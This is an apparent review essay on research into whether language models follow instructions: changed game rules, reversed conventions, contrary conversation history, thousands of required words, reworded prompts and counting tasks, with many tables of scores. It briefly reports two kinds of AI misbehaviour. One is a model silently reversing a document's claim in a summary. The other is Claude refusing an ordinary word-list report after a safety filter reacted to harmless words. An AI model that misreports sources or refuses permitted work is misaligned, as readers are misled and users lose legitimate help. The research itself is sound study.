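where *r* measures how far the program met the requirements, from 0 to 1, and *p* rates any added or incompatible mechanism from 0 to 3. A program that met 80 per cent of the requirements for its rules, but added a complete extra system with a rating of 2, would score only 13. A low average can therefore come from missing rules, from unrequested additions or from both. A language model did the grading. Its ranking of programs agreed fairly well with that of human graders, with a correlation of 0.78, but this doesn't establish that an average of 46 is the right level.

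The variants made little difference to scores. Cai and colleagues compared each model's average score on the nine variants of a game with its score on the base game. The variant average was lower in 47 cases and higher in 43, and the median difference was about two points.

Changed rules may still cause trouble. The comparison is between one unusual game and another, because the researchers had already added unusual rules to the base games to discourage models from reproducing the standard versions. In their Snake, the snake can leave through the top or bottom edge and return on the opposite side, but the left and right edges kill it. Many of the variants also changed something like a speed or a map, which a model can often handle by changing a number.

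The specifications were also much more explicit than most users' requests. The Snake specification states that its edges differ from those in the conventional game, and it repeats or applies the edge rule in six of its seven sections, whereas a user would more likely mention it once.

Repeating a requirement may not help much, though. In a smaller trial with three models, the average overall score was 50.6 with a brief description of each game, 68.6 with the full specification, and 68.4 with the specification plus a checklist of required behaviours. If the models had mainly been overlooking requirements, restating them should have raised the score. The evidence is weak, because each average rests on one program per model and game, and some scores varied widely. One of Qwen3.7 Plus's games fell from 73 to 7 when the checklist was added. In the main study, GPT-5.6 Sol's three attempts at the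 same game also sometimes scored far apart.

It is hard to judge from these figures whether newer models do better. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 70.0 for meeting the specification, and the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 69.7. But the test limited what the models could do, because Cai and colleagues switched off extended reasoning, made each model write its program as four separate files without going back to earlier ones, and did not let it run the result. People who use coding agents normally let them reason at length, return to earlier files and run the program, and would expect them to notice a crash and repair it. None of the 14 models belongs to the GPT-6 generation.

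Nobody appears to have run a controlled retest of this kind on current models. A useful one would have models program a familiar game several times with its usual rules and several times with one rule changed, with reasoning on and able to run their code. The evidence so far supports the claim that programs often run while breaking stated rules, but it does not show how much of this comes from models following the game's usual rules instead.

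### Tests that repeat the misreading

Letting a model run its code should remove many crashes, but it may do less to correct misread rules. A test compares what a program does in some situation with an expected result. If the model that wrote the program also chooses the expected result, it may make the same mistake in both.

Suppose a model programs the Snake game above but makes all four edges deadly, as in many ordinary versions. It then writes a test that moves the snake up from the top row and checks that the game ends. The user sees that the tests passed, but the edge test shows only that the program matches the model's reading of the rule.

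The chance that a misreading survives is the chance that it gets into the program multiplied by the chance that the test then repeats it. If a model misreads a rule one time in ten, and whoever writes the test independently makes the same mistake just as often, the error survives one time in a hundred. If the test always repeats the program's mistake, it never catches the error, which then survives one time in ten.

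A correct test can also miss the same case as the program. For the rule that a player with no pieces left loses, an obvious test sets up a board with three pieces for A and none for V, and expects the game to end. The faulty function from the earlier example passes this test. To catch the error, the test's writer would have to think of the placing phase, which the function's writer forgot.

The risk is greatest when the model derives its tests from the finished code. *AI GameStore* (2026) describes a process in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a game, and a language model then writes test scripts based on the game's source code and fixes the game until it passes. Such tests are good at finding crashes and controls that do nothing, but poor at finding misread rules, because they are based on code that already contains the misreading. In the *AI GameStore* process, a human player then tries the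 game and asks for corrections.

If a different model programs a game again from the written rules, it should be less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes. *GENSTRAT* (2026), which tests models' strategic reasoning with generated games, has a model from another family rebuild each game from its rulebook alone. Any disagreement between the two versions points to a possible error. When the researchers planted rule changes in ten of their games, this check flagged 66 of the 68 harmful changes and none of the harmless ones.

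That rate is impressive, but planted changes are easier to catch than natural misreadings. The researchers put each change into only one of the two versions, so a careful rebuild was bound to differ. Two models that learned ordinary Snake from many of the same websites could both misread the rules and make the top edge deadly, and their programs would then agree despite the mistake.

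## Instructions that contradict a model's habits

When an experiment changes a game's rules, a model may do poorly only because the game is hard. Some experiments avoid this problem by asking for something easy that is incompatible with the model's usual response, such as the wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly.

### The wrong answer on purpose

Farajidizaji and Raina tested five small models from the open Qwen3.5 family, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They gave the models three familiar tasks, each with an ordinary instruction and a conflicting one. The conflicting instructions were to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, to label positive texts negative and negative texts positive, and to give twice the correct answer to an arithmetic problem. All five models share a design and a training procedure,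 so differences between them should come mainly from size.

A model that cannot do the arithmetic will also fail to give the usual answer, which could pass for obedience. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore counted only the questions that a model got right under the ordinary instruction, and defined the failure rate as

*F* = P( usual answer under the conflicting instruction | correct answer under the ordinary one )

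If a model normally gets 80 questions right, and still gives the right answer to 60 of them when told not to, *F* is 75 per cent. The table shows one set of questions for each task, and all figures are percentages.

| Parameters | Reading: accuracy | Reading: *F* | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: *F* | Arithmetic: accuracy | Arithmetic: *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70 | 96 | 88 | 96 | 9 | 61 |
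| 2 billion | 81 | 98 | 90 | 90 | 6 | 22 |
| 4 billion | 91 | 81 | 90 | 29 | 48 | 20 |
| 9 billion | 93 | 25 | 89 | 20 | 78 | 5 |
| 27 billion | 95 | 4 | 90 | 3 | 97 | 18 |

Larger models tend to be both more accurate and more obedient, but one can improve without the other. On the sentiment task, accuracy barely changed while the rate of failure to follow the instruction fell from 96 to 3 per cent, so the larger models cannot have become more obedient by getting better at the task. On the reading task, accuracy rose 11 points between the models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, but obedience did not improve.

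In the arithmetic column, the failure rates of the two smallest models mean little because each solved fewer than 20 of the 180 problems. The rise at 27 billion parameters is based on many more solved problems, but the same model failed only 6 and 1 per cent of the time on two other arithmetic sets.

The wording of an instruction mattered a great deal for models of intermediate size. Each conflicting instruction came in three phrasings. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points between phrasings. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the deviation was about one point.

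These results do not show what the largest models do, because the study covers only one family of models, stops at 27 billion parameters and switches reasoning off. For reading and sentiment, Farajidizaji and Raina compared the probabilities the model gave to the permitted first tokens instead of letting it write an answer. This measures an immediate reaction well, but people rarely use a leading model this way. The failure rate of 3 per cent on simple reversals also does not show that the rate would stay low on a harder request.

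### Eight conventions reversed

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of habits in *Inverse IFEval*. They looked for conventions in the example responses that developers use for instruction tuning, then wrote 1,012 questions that require the opposite, half in English and half in Chinese. The table gives an example of each type of question, with the English scores of three of the 22 models tested.

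| Type | Example | o3, high effort | Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed question | A sum whose answer, 1,520, is not among the options | 57 | 30 | 66 |
| Deliberate typos | Three sentences containing one, two and three typos | 88 | 84 | 68 |
| Code without comments | A database command with no explanatory notes | 83 | 80 | 85 |
| Unusual formatting | Ten pieces of fitness advice with no list or paragraph breaks | 68 | 47 | 72 |
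| Deliberately wrong answers | Ten easy questions, only five of them to be answered correctly | 79 | 90 | 33 |
| Misleading resemblance | How far two runners go on a 400-metre path, given their speeds | 71 | 62 | 63 |
| Instructions changed midway | Several questions withdrawn in turn, leaving one about triangles | 85 | 61 | 78 |
| False source text | Who wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, according to a passage that credits H. G. Wells | 82 | 85 | 76 |

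A language model scores each response against written criteria. For each type of instruction, Zhang and colleagues chose the model that scored most accurately and refined its instructions, which raised agreement with human experts from 88 to 98 per cent. This accuracy is enough to separate most of the models tested, but barely enough to separate the top three. OpenAI's o3 came first with 75.7 in English and 76.5 in Chinese, just ahead of o3-mini and GPT-5. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 without reasoning came last, with 30.4 and 31.4.

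Models rank differently on the reversed version than on IFEval, an established test of ordinary checkable requests such as a word limit. The largest Qwen3 model without reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval and at least eight places lower on the reversed version.

The overall scores do not measure habit alone. The flawed questions don't tell the model to reject the options, so a model that picks one has not violated an explicit instruction. On one of these questions, Claude Opus 4 worked out that a cup weighed 75 grams, found no such option, and chose 45 as a reasonable middle value. This was a poor answer to an underspecified instruction, and it would have been better to mention the problem.

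Other failures look like plain slips. When asked for three typos in a sentence, Claude Opus 4 made four, so it doesn't seem to have been reverting to correct spelling. Habit is easier to see in the case of ByteDance's Doubao model, which was told to answer only one of five easy questions correctly and got all five right. In another case, a problem stated that a car weighed 1,500 kilograms and then asked for its weight. Claude Opus 4 set up the equations of motion and arrived at about 91.

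Size and reasoning both helped. In English, Qwen3 with reasoning scored 49.2 at 30 billion parameters and 54.2 at 235 billion. Without reasoning, the larger model scored 40.3, well below the smaller model with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model interpret an odd request, plan its response and check a draft before answering.

Most of the failures seem to be within the models' power to avoid. When Zhang and colleagues drew 32 responses to each question and kept the best, four of five models approached or passed 90. This shows that a model can comply, not that it usually does. If it complied with a request only one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts would still be

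1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%

A user who asks once gets the one in ten.

ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* product page lists scores for somewhat newer models. Gemini 3 Flash leads with 80.9, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 79.6 and ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Pro with 78.9. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 72.4 and GPT-5.2 scores 72.3. Google's models clearly improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 70.6 in English and 74.5 in Chinese, but GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5.

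The scores also do not closely follow general ability. GPT-5 mini scores 74.8, slightly above GPT-5.2, although it trails GPT-5.2 by ten points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that Seed2.0 trails Claude considerably in coding, yet Seed2.0 Pro scores well above Claude on this test. ByteDance researchers helped create the test, which may have given Seed2.0's developers a better idea of what to train for. The comparison also does not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

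### When reasoning leads back to the familiar problem

Reasoning did not help with every type of task in Inverse IFEval. On the flawed questions in English, the largest Qwen3 model scored 35 without reasoning and 6 with it. A model that thinks for longer can find a reason to choose one of the options, as Claude Opus 4 did with the cup.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found similar behaviour where the instruction was explicit. They altered 84 competition-style mathematics problems and wrote 80 variations on well-known puzzles, so that the familiar method no longer gave the right answer. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile, so working out how many there would be was trivial. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and calculated the Fibonacci sequence, as the original puzzle requires. Another puzzle included a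 statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which the model treated as a typo.

To rule out simple misunderstanding, Jang and colleagues had another model check whether the opening of the reasoning reflected the stated conditions, and calculated accuracy only over the attempts that passed. On the altered problems from one competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B understood the conditions more often than its counterpart Qwen2.5-32B, which does not reason at length (82 per cent of the time against 76). But QwQ-32B made less use of the conditions it had understood, solving 49 per cent of the attempts that passed, against 59 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. The margins of error overlap and both models are old, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The written reasoning is stronger evidence, because in it the models mention the condition and explain it away.

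More reasoning probably helps when the model treats the unusual part of the request, "permanently infertile", as a condition to satisfy. If the model takes those words for a likely mistake, the extra reasoning gives it time to change the problem back to its usual form.

### Earlier answers that break the instruction

Some habits aren't tied to a particular subject. When an assistant has already broken an instruction several times in a conversation, the most plausible continuation is to break it again. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how strong this pressure to repeat the violation can get before models stop following the instruction.

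In each trial, a user asked the model to answer every question in the conversation in a set way, such as with "USA", and then asked a factual question. Camassa and Shiller wrote the model's first *N* answers themselves, all as "EU". The user then asked one more question, which the model answered on its own. "USA" counted as following the instruction and "EU" as following the pattern. They ran 35 sets of questions at each of 12 values of *N* from 1 to 50, for a total of 420 trials per model and instruction.

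Of the 16 instructions, five called for a fixed phrase, such as "USA", "The earth is round" or "I hate being helpful". Eight called for a full response, such as a Russian translation after a run of French ones, or JavaScript code after a run of Python. The other three were added later to test why the first two groups gave different results.

The table shows how often each of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over all values of *N*, and how often it correctly predicted its own behaviour on the fixed phrases. All figures are in per cent.

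| Model | Fixed phrase | Full response | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 57 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 62 | 90 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26 | 32 | 100 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 54 | 89 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11 | 22 | 99 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10 | 57 | 45 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8 | 38 | 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 42 | 100 |
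| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 19 | 100 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 | 98 |

These averages depend on the values of *N*, half of which are 8 or lower. A model that obeyed perfectly up to eight contrary answers and never beyond that would average 50 per cent. With fixed phrases, most of the models complied half the time or less by the third contrary answer. Llama 3.3 still complied 95 per cent of the time after 50 contrary answers.

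Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 49 per cent of the time overall, but 87 per cent when the phrase was true or favourable to helpfulness and 6 per cent when it was false or hostile. Its trained values seem to have made it more likely to follow the first kind of instruction and less likely to follow the second. Across all the models the difference was much smaller, at 12 points, and it sometimes went the other way. Kimi K2, for example, was 51 points better at working a dislike of helpfulness into its full responses than a liking for it.

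General ability did little to predict compliance. On fixed phrases, compliance had no significant correlation with GPQA or with IFBench, another test of instruction following. On full responses, the correlations were 0.35 with GPQA and 0.55 with IFBench. With only 13 models, even a correlation of 0.55 narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, so a moderate link is still possible. But the results do show that a strong model isn't necessarily robust.

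Larger models did not reliably do better either, even within a family. Qwen3 235B did worse than Qwen3 30B on both kinds of instruction, and Gemma-3 27B did worse than the 12B version on fixed phrases. Farajidizaji and Raina found the opposite for Qwen3.5, but the two studies tested instructions against different habits. A larger model may be better at withholding a correct answer and also quicker to pick up a pattern in the conversation. *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning under unrealistic rules, cites earlier work in which larger models relied on memorised heuristics when the rules contradicted what they had learned.

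The three added instructions help to explain why models complied more often when asked for full responses. In one, the model had to classify each question as science or humanities after a run of answers reading "economics". This requires reading the question but produces a single word, and the three models tested complied 43 per cent of the time, close to their 39 per cent for "USA". In the other two, the model had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals or geography. Compliance was 57 and 69 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for ordinary full responses. A run of identical short answers therefore seems to weaken an instruction most, and real conversations seldom contain one.

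Reasoning greatly improved compliance. With reasoning set to medium, GPT-5.2 followed 92 per cent of the full-response instructions, up from 57. On fixed phrases it reached 64 per cent, up from a baseline that Camassa and Shiller give as 10 per cent in one place and 17 in another. Hermes-4 rose from 2 to 68 per cent on fixed phrases.

Some of the remaining failures may come from doubt about what the user wants. A user who has received 43 French translations without complaint may well want French, and Hermes-4 reasoned this way before concluding that the request for Russian was a mistake. Camassa and Shiller tested this explanation by warning six models that some of the answers would not be their own. In the "USA" trials, compliance rose from 14 to 54 per cent for Gemma-3 12B but only from 7 to 11 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It fell from 100 to 52 per cent for Llama 3.3, though in fewer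 trials. Doubt about the user's wishes explains a good part of the problem for some models and very little for others.

Asking a model whether it will comply is not a reliable check. Camassa and Shiller asked each model, before the last question, to predict how it would answer, and 83.5 per cent of the predictions were right. But the models followed the instruction in only 27 per cent of these trials, so always predicting failure would have been right 73 per cent of the time. Llama 3.3 predicted it would comply in 14 per cent of trials and complied in 93 per cent. Asking for a prediction also changed how often some models complied. Compliance fell from 41 to 14 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose from 10 to 33 per cent for GPT-5.2.

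### Competition between the instruction and the habit

These results fit an account in which the instruction and the habit each make their own response more likely, and the stronger one usually wins. A simple way to write this is

P(follow) = σ( *s* − *h* )

where *s* is the support that the instruction gives to the requested response, *h* is the support that habit gives to the usual one, and σ again turns a difference into a probability. If *s* exceeds *h* by 2, the model complies 88 per cent of the time. If *h* exceeds *s* by 2, it complies 12 per cent of the time.

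The formula is only an illustration, but it fits several findings. Each contrary answer adds to *h*, so compliance can collapse after two or three. Clearer phrasing adds to *s*. When *s* and *h* are equal, raising *s* by one unit increases compliance from 50 to 73 per cent, but when *s* already exceeds *h* by 4, the same increase adds only about one percentage point. That would explain why wording mattered so much for the middle-sized Qwen models and so little for the largest.

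Training can evidently make a model more likely to follow instructions that contradict its habits. Camassa and Shiller compared OLMo, an open model, at three stages of training. After instruction tuning alone, it followed 4 per cent of the full-response instructions. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses raised this to 22 per cent, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks did not raise it further.

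Habits probably have more than one source, and one is how often something appears in the training text. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), in a review of earlier work, reports that models resist mixed evidence against a fact more strongly when the fact is popular. It also describes an experiment that changed the rules of the puzzle game Baba Is You, where models kept acting on the familiar rules. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) similarly reports that models keep using a logical operator's ordinary meaning after a prompt redefines it.

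Later training can also create habits, including a preference for true statements. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), GPT-4o was instructed to report only what a document stated, but it sometimes reported the opposite of a claim in the document without saying so. This is troubling because a reader of the summary would have no reason to suspect the change.

This account is weak because one can say after any failure that the habit must have been stronger. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure a habit's strength separately and then predict which instructions will fail. Camassa and Shiller suggest that parts of the network specialised in copying repeated text may override the instruction, but they base this on other research and did not look inside the models.

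It is also unclear at what stage the model fails to follow the instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure: the reasoning misses an instruction, it resolves a conflict wrongly, or it reaches the right decision but the response does not carry it out. Hermes-4's switch to French is the second kind. In another trial, an example of the third, it noted that the earlier "EU" answers were mistakes and concluded that it should say "USA", but still answered "EU". Like the refuted moves in atomic chess, this is hard to explain as a failure to understand the instruction. The earlier answers may have influenced the response more than the model's own conclusion did, but a single trace cannot show whether this happened.

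The largest gap in the explanation is why the models differ. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and has as many parameters as Hermes-4, yet on fixed phrases one almost always complied and the other almost never did. Camassa and Shiller mention Meta's training methods, its training data and the way its software formats conversations as possible reasons, but don't settle the question.

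## Tests with thousands of constraints, reworded constraints and one repeated rule

A model may fail to follow a specification simply because it has so many constraints to meet, even if none of them is unusual. Researchers can easily test this by adding constraints until the model starts to miss some. Progress since 2025 has been clearest on this problem.

### From 500 required words to 5,000

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called IFScale. It asks a model to write a business report that includes every word on a list, with each word given as a separate instruction. The words come from annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. The lists run from 10 words to 500, and a program searches the finished report for each word.

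The researchers tested 20 models, with five reports at each list length. With lists of 500 words, the best model included 68 per cent of them. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect on lists of up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start. Llama 4 Scout's score fell steeply on quite short lists and then levelled off at a very low level.

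When a model missed a word, it usually left it out, but sometimes it used a related form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". With a list of 500 words, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for each one it altered. With lists of 150 to 200 words, models missed words near the end more often than words near the beginning, but this bias faded on longer lists. Putting the most important instructions first may therefore help with a moderately long prompt but do little for a very long one.

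The scores depend on more than how many words a model can keep track of. When given a list of 500 words to include, o3 wrote reports of about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to come from the list to include them all. Its score of 62.8 per cent is probably due in part to how little it wrote.

In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, ran the test again and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026). It first retested three of the old models. Their results were within 3 percentage points of the earlier ones on short lists and within about 10 points on lists of 500 words, which is close enough to compare the two years.

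The newer models included all 500 words. To find their limits, Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words.

| Model | Words included | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 99% on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000 | Reports that stopped partway with an apology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very high on lists of up to 5,000 | On longer lists, little or no report after long reasoning |
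| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half at 5,000 | Refusals to write a report at all |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Falling from about 750; little more than half at 2,000 | None described |

Several of these failures are of a new kind. Gemini sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and had none left for the report. Claude's refusals seem to have come from a safety filter that reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Arize removed the dangerous words from the vocabulary and still had to retry many requests, so Claude's accuracy covers only the reports it wrote.

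GPT-5.5 sometimes began a report, stopped, and explained that it could not fit 4,000 exact terms into a coherent document. Arize reasonably counts this as a failure, but it is better than silently omitting terms because the user learns that the work is incomplete, though perhaps only after reading to the end.

The number of runs was small: Arize recorded 92 calls to GPT-5.5, 120 to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, spread over all the list lengths and including trial runs. A model that produced five perfect reports in five attempts could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 55 per cent, since 0.55⁵ is about 5 per cent. Arize also has a commercial interest in the result. Its article concludes that long instruction files are now "a verification problem", which its product addresses. The improvement at 500 words is so large that neither point casts much doubt on it, and Arize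 has published its code and data, but the exact limits of each model are much less certain.

A more serious limitation is that a test using a list of words may not show how well models follow other instructions. Each word has to appear only once, anywhere in the report, and including one hardly affects the others, so the model can go down the list and write a sentence for each. An instruction such as "do not edit the tests" applies at every step of a programming session, and a single lapse breaks it. The required words also don't contradict a model's habits, as the reversed instructions in other experiments did. Arize describes its result as evidence that long instruction files can work, but acknowledges that it doesn't prove that models will follow every kind of instruction in them.

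### How small error rates add up

A report that contains 99 per cent of 5,000 required words still lacks 50 of them, so it fails when scored on full compliance.

Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, and meeting one has no effect on the chance of meeting another. The chance of meeting the first two is *p* × *p*, and the chance of meeting all *n* is

P(all met) = *p*ⁿ

The table gives this chance for a few values, in per cent.

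| Chance of meeting each constraint | 5 constraints | 20 constraints | 100 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59 | 12 | under 0.1 |
| 95% | 77 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 95 | 82 | 37 |
| 99.9% | 99.5 | 98 | 90 |

One can also work backwards from a target. To meet all 100 constraints 90 per cent of the time, a model needs

*p* = 0.9^(1/100) ≈ 0.9989

or about one miss in every 950 constraints. This is why the last fraction of a percentage point matters so much in long specifications. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like a rounding difference on a chart of per-constraint accuracy, but it takes full compliance with 100 constraints from 37 to 90 per cent.

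*SWE-IF* (2025), a test of code generation, reports this pattern in practice. Even the best models followed a single instruction less than 90 per cent of the time. When given three or more instructions, most of the advanced models followed them all in under half of the tasks.

### Constraints that affect one another

Real constraints are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. It will be too high if adding constraints makes each one harder to meet.

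Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, kept a task the same and added compatible instructions to it, up to ten for a piece of writing and up to six for a short program. They then tried to predict how often six models from 2024 would follow every instruction. When they multiplied the success rates for each instruction when given alone, the predictions for writing were off by an average of 21 percentage points with five instructions and 34 with ten. When they used each instruction's success rate in the presence of the others, the errors fell to 4 and 2 points.

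Multiplication therefore worked well, but *p* fell as the number of instructions grew. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length in 97 per cent of programs when that was the only style instruction, but in 2 per cent when there were five others. Accuracy on short requests may therefore be a very poor predictor of accuracy on long ones.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. If some requests are easy for a model and others are very hard, its failures will cluster in the hard ones, leaving more of the others free of errors.

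Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, measured both figures on realistic instructions. They combined the system prompts of 50 AI agents, including well-known commercial ones, with user requests to make 707 instructions, which averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest per-constraint accuracy, at 59.8 per cent, and QwQ-32B had the highest full compliance, at 27.2 per cent.

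With a *p* of 0.598 and 11.9 constraints, the formula predicts full compliance of only about 0.2 per cent. Clustering does not explain the whole difference, though, because the number of constraints varied from one instruction to another. If half the instructions had 2 constraints and the other half had 22, the average would be 12. A model with an independent 60 per cent chance of meeting each constraint would still comply fully with 18 per cent of the instructions, almost all of them those with 2 constraints. Almost no output met all the constraints in instructions of more than 6,000 words, which supports this explanation.

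Unlike a test based on a list of words, AGENTIF includes many constraints that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a formatting rule for answers above a certain length. o1-mini scored 37.5 per cent on these conditional constraints, compared with 59.8 per cent on constraints stated plainly. Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had failed, removed the conditions, and ran them again. The models now complied in more than 30 per cent of cases, which suggests that they had misjudged whether the rule applied. In the remaining cases they still failed.

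AGENTIF tested models from early 2025 or before and relied partly on GPT-4o for grading, so its low scores do not describe current models. But a perfect score on 500 words doesn't show that current models have overcome these problems.

### The same request in slightly different words

IFEval, the established test of whether models follow requests that a program can check, contains 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint. A typical prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. GPT-5 meets every constraint in 95.9 per cent of the prompts, so the test can show little further progress.

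Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, asked whether such scores survive small changes to the prompt. Their paper, which appeared at a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2026, describes an extended test called IFEval++. A language model wrote nine variants of each prompt, three in each of these ways:

- Rephrasing keeps the request the same, so the sleep prompt asks for "a blog-style article" that is still at least 400 words long.
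- Adding a distractor introduces another, compatible constraint, such as a single blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original constraint.
- Changing the requirement or the task keeps the same type of constraint, for instance by asking for around 450 words.

A second automatic check removed faulty variants. In trials with deliberate errors, it caught more than 99 per cent of them.

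The measure, reliable@10, is the share of prompts for which a model passes the original and all nine variants.

| Model | IFEval accuracy (%) | Reliable@10 (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 71.0 | 22.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 27.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 61.8 |

Part of each drop is arithmetic, because a model that has to pass ten times has ten chances to fail. If GPT-5 passed each version 95.9 per cent of the time, independently, it would pass all ten 66 per cent of the time. It did better than that, so its failures must cluster on particular prompts. Running the original prompt ten times, with some randomness in the output, would show how much the rewording adds to the drop.

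There is better evidence that small changes matter. In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. With the small model Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could cause many responses to fail.

GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings for 90.4 per cent of prompts, but only 86.5 per cent when the variants contained an added constraint. Since the program did not check the added constraint, the lower score looks like the interference that Harada and colleagues found, on a much smaller scale.

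Newer models are more reliable on this test. Accuracy on the original prompts rose by 34 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5, and reliable@10 rose by 50. But the two measures can rank models differently. A 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 came 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10. Llama 3.3, which followed its instructions unusually well in Camassa and Shiller's experiments, was the most reliable open model.

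Dong and colleagues asked two small models how confident they were of complying, and the answers predicted the outcome little better than chance. Generating several responses and using a program to select one that passed worked much better. With three attempts at each prompt, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 overtook Llama 3.3. But this works only if someone can write a program that checks the constraint, which is easy for a word limit and difficult for an instruction about tone.

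### Rules for business assistants

Businesses typically give their chatbots rules of this harder kind, covering tone, scope and when to pass a customer on to a person. Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, compared models on 600 queries from the internal benchmark of their employer, Yellow.ai, which sells AI assistants to businesses. Each model played one of five roles, such as an IT support agent, and answered from passages of reference material. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted how many instructions each answer violated.

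| Model | Violations | Average per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 660 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 731 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 756 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 1.3 |
| o4-mini | 812 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,061 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1,121 | 1.9 |

GPT-5 made 38 per cent fewer violations than DeepSeek-R1 and 19 per cent fewer than o4-mini, both earlier reasoning models, and 13 per cent fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even GPT-5 averaged more than one violation per answer, although this average doesn't show how many answers had none.

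Tripathi and colleagues conclude that reasoning significantly improves compliance and that reasoning models consistently beat the others, but their own results are more mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, neither of which reasoned at length, did better than the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In the cleanest comparison, turning on reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced violations by 9 per cent, from 1,202 to 1,094.

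Claude Sonnet 4's position is hard to judge because it graded the answers, including its own. Tripathi and colleagues report that its grades agreed well with those of human graders, but give no figure. The comparison suggests that models became moderately better at following business rules during 2025. It includes no model newer than GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether the much larger gains on word lists extend to such rules.

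### Counting identical letters

A test can also require a model to apply a single rule many times, rather than follow a long list of different constraints. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave models a string such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many letters it contained, which in effect means adding one for each letter. The models could not use tools. Dai and Fan started with a single letter and added one at a time until the model had clearly lost count.

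After a wrong answer, most models still answered some longer strings correctly, so a single error does not show that a model has reached its limit. Dai and Fan therefore fitted two success rates to each model's results, one above a half for strings up to a length τ and one below a half for longer strings. The best-fitting τ is the model's counting capacity, the length up to which it usually gives the exact answer.

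Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 letters and the highest was 627. Accuracy stayed near 100 per cent, then fell sharply over a short range. Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, and some models gave answers exactly 100 too low, as if they had counted correctly but skipped one hundred.

Newer models have not reliably improved, and in some model families the capacity has fallen. The median capacity rose from 35 for models released in 2023, of which there were only four, to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median amount of text a model could accept grew about 80-fold.

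| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |

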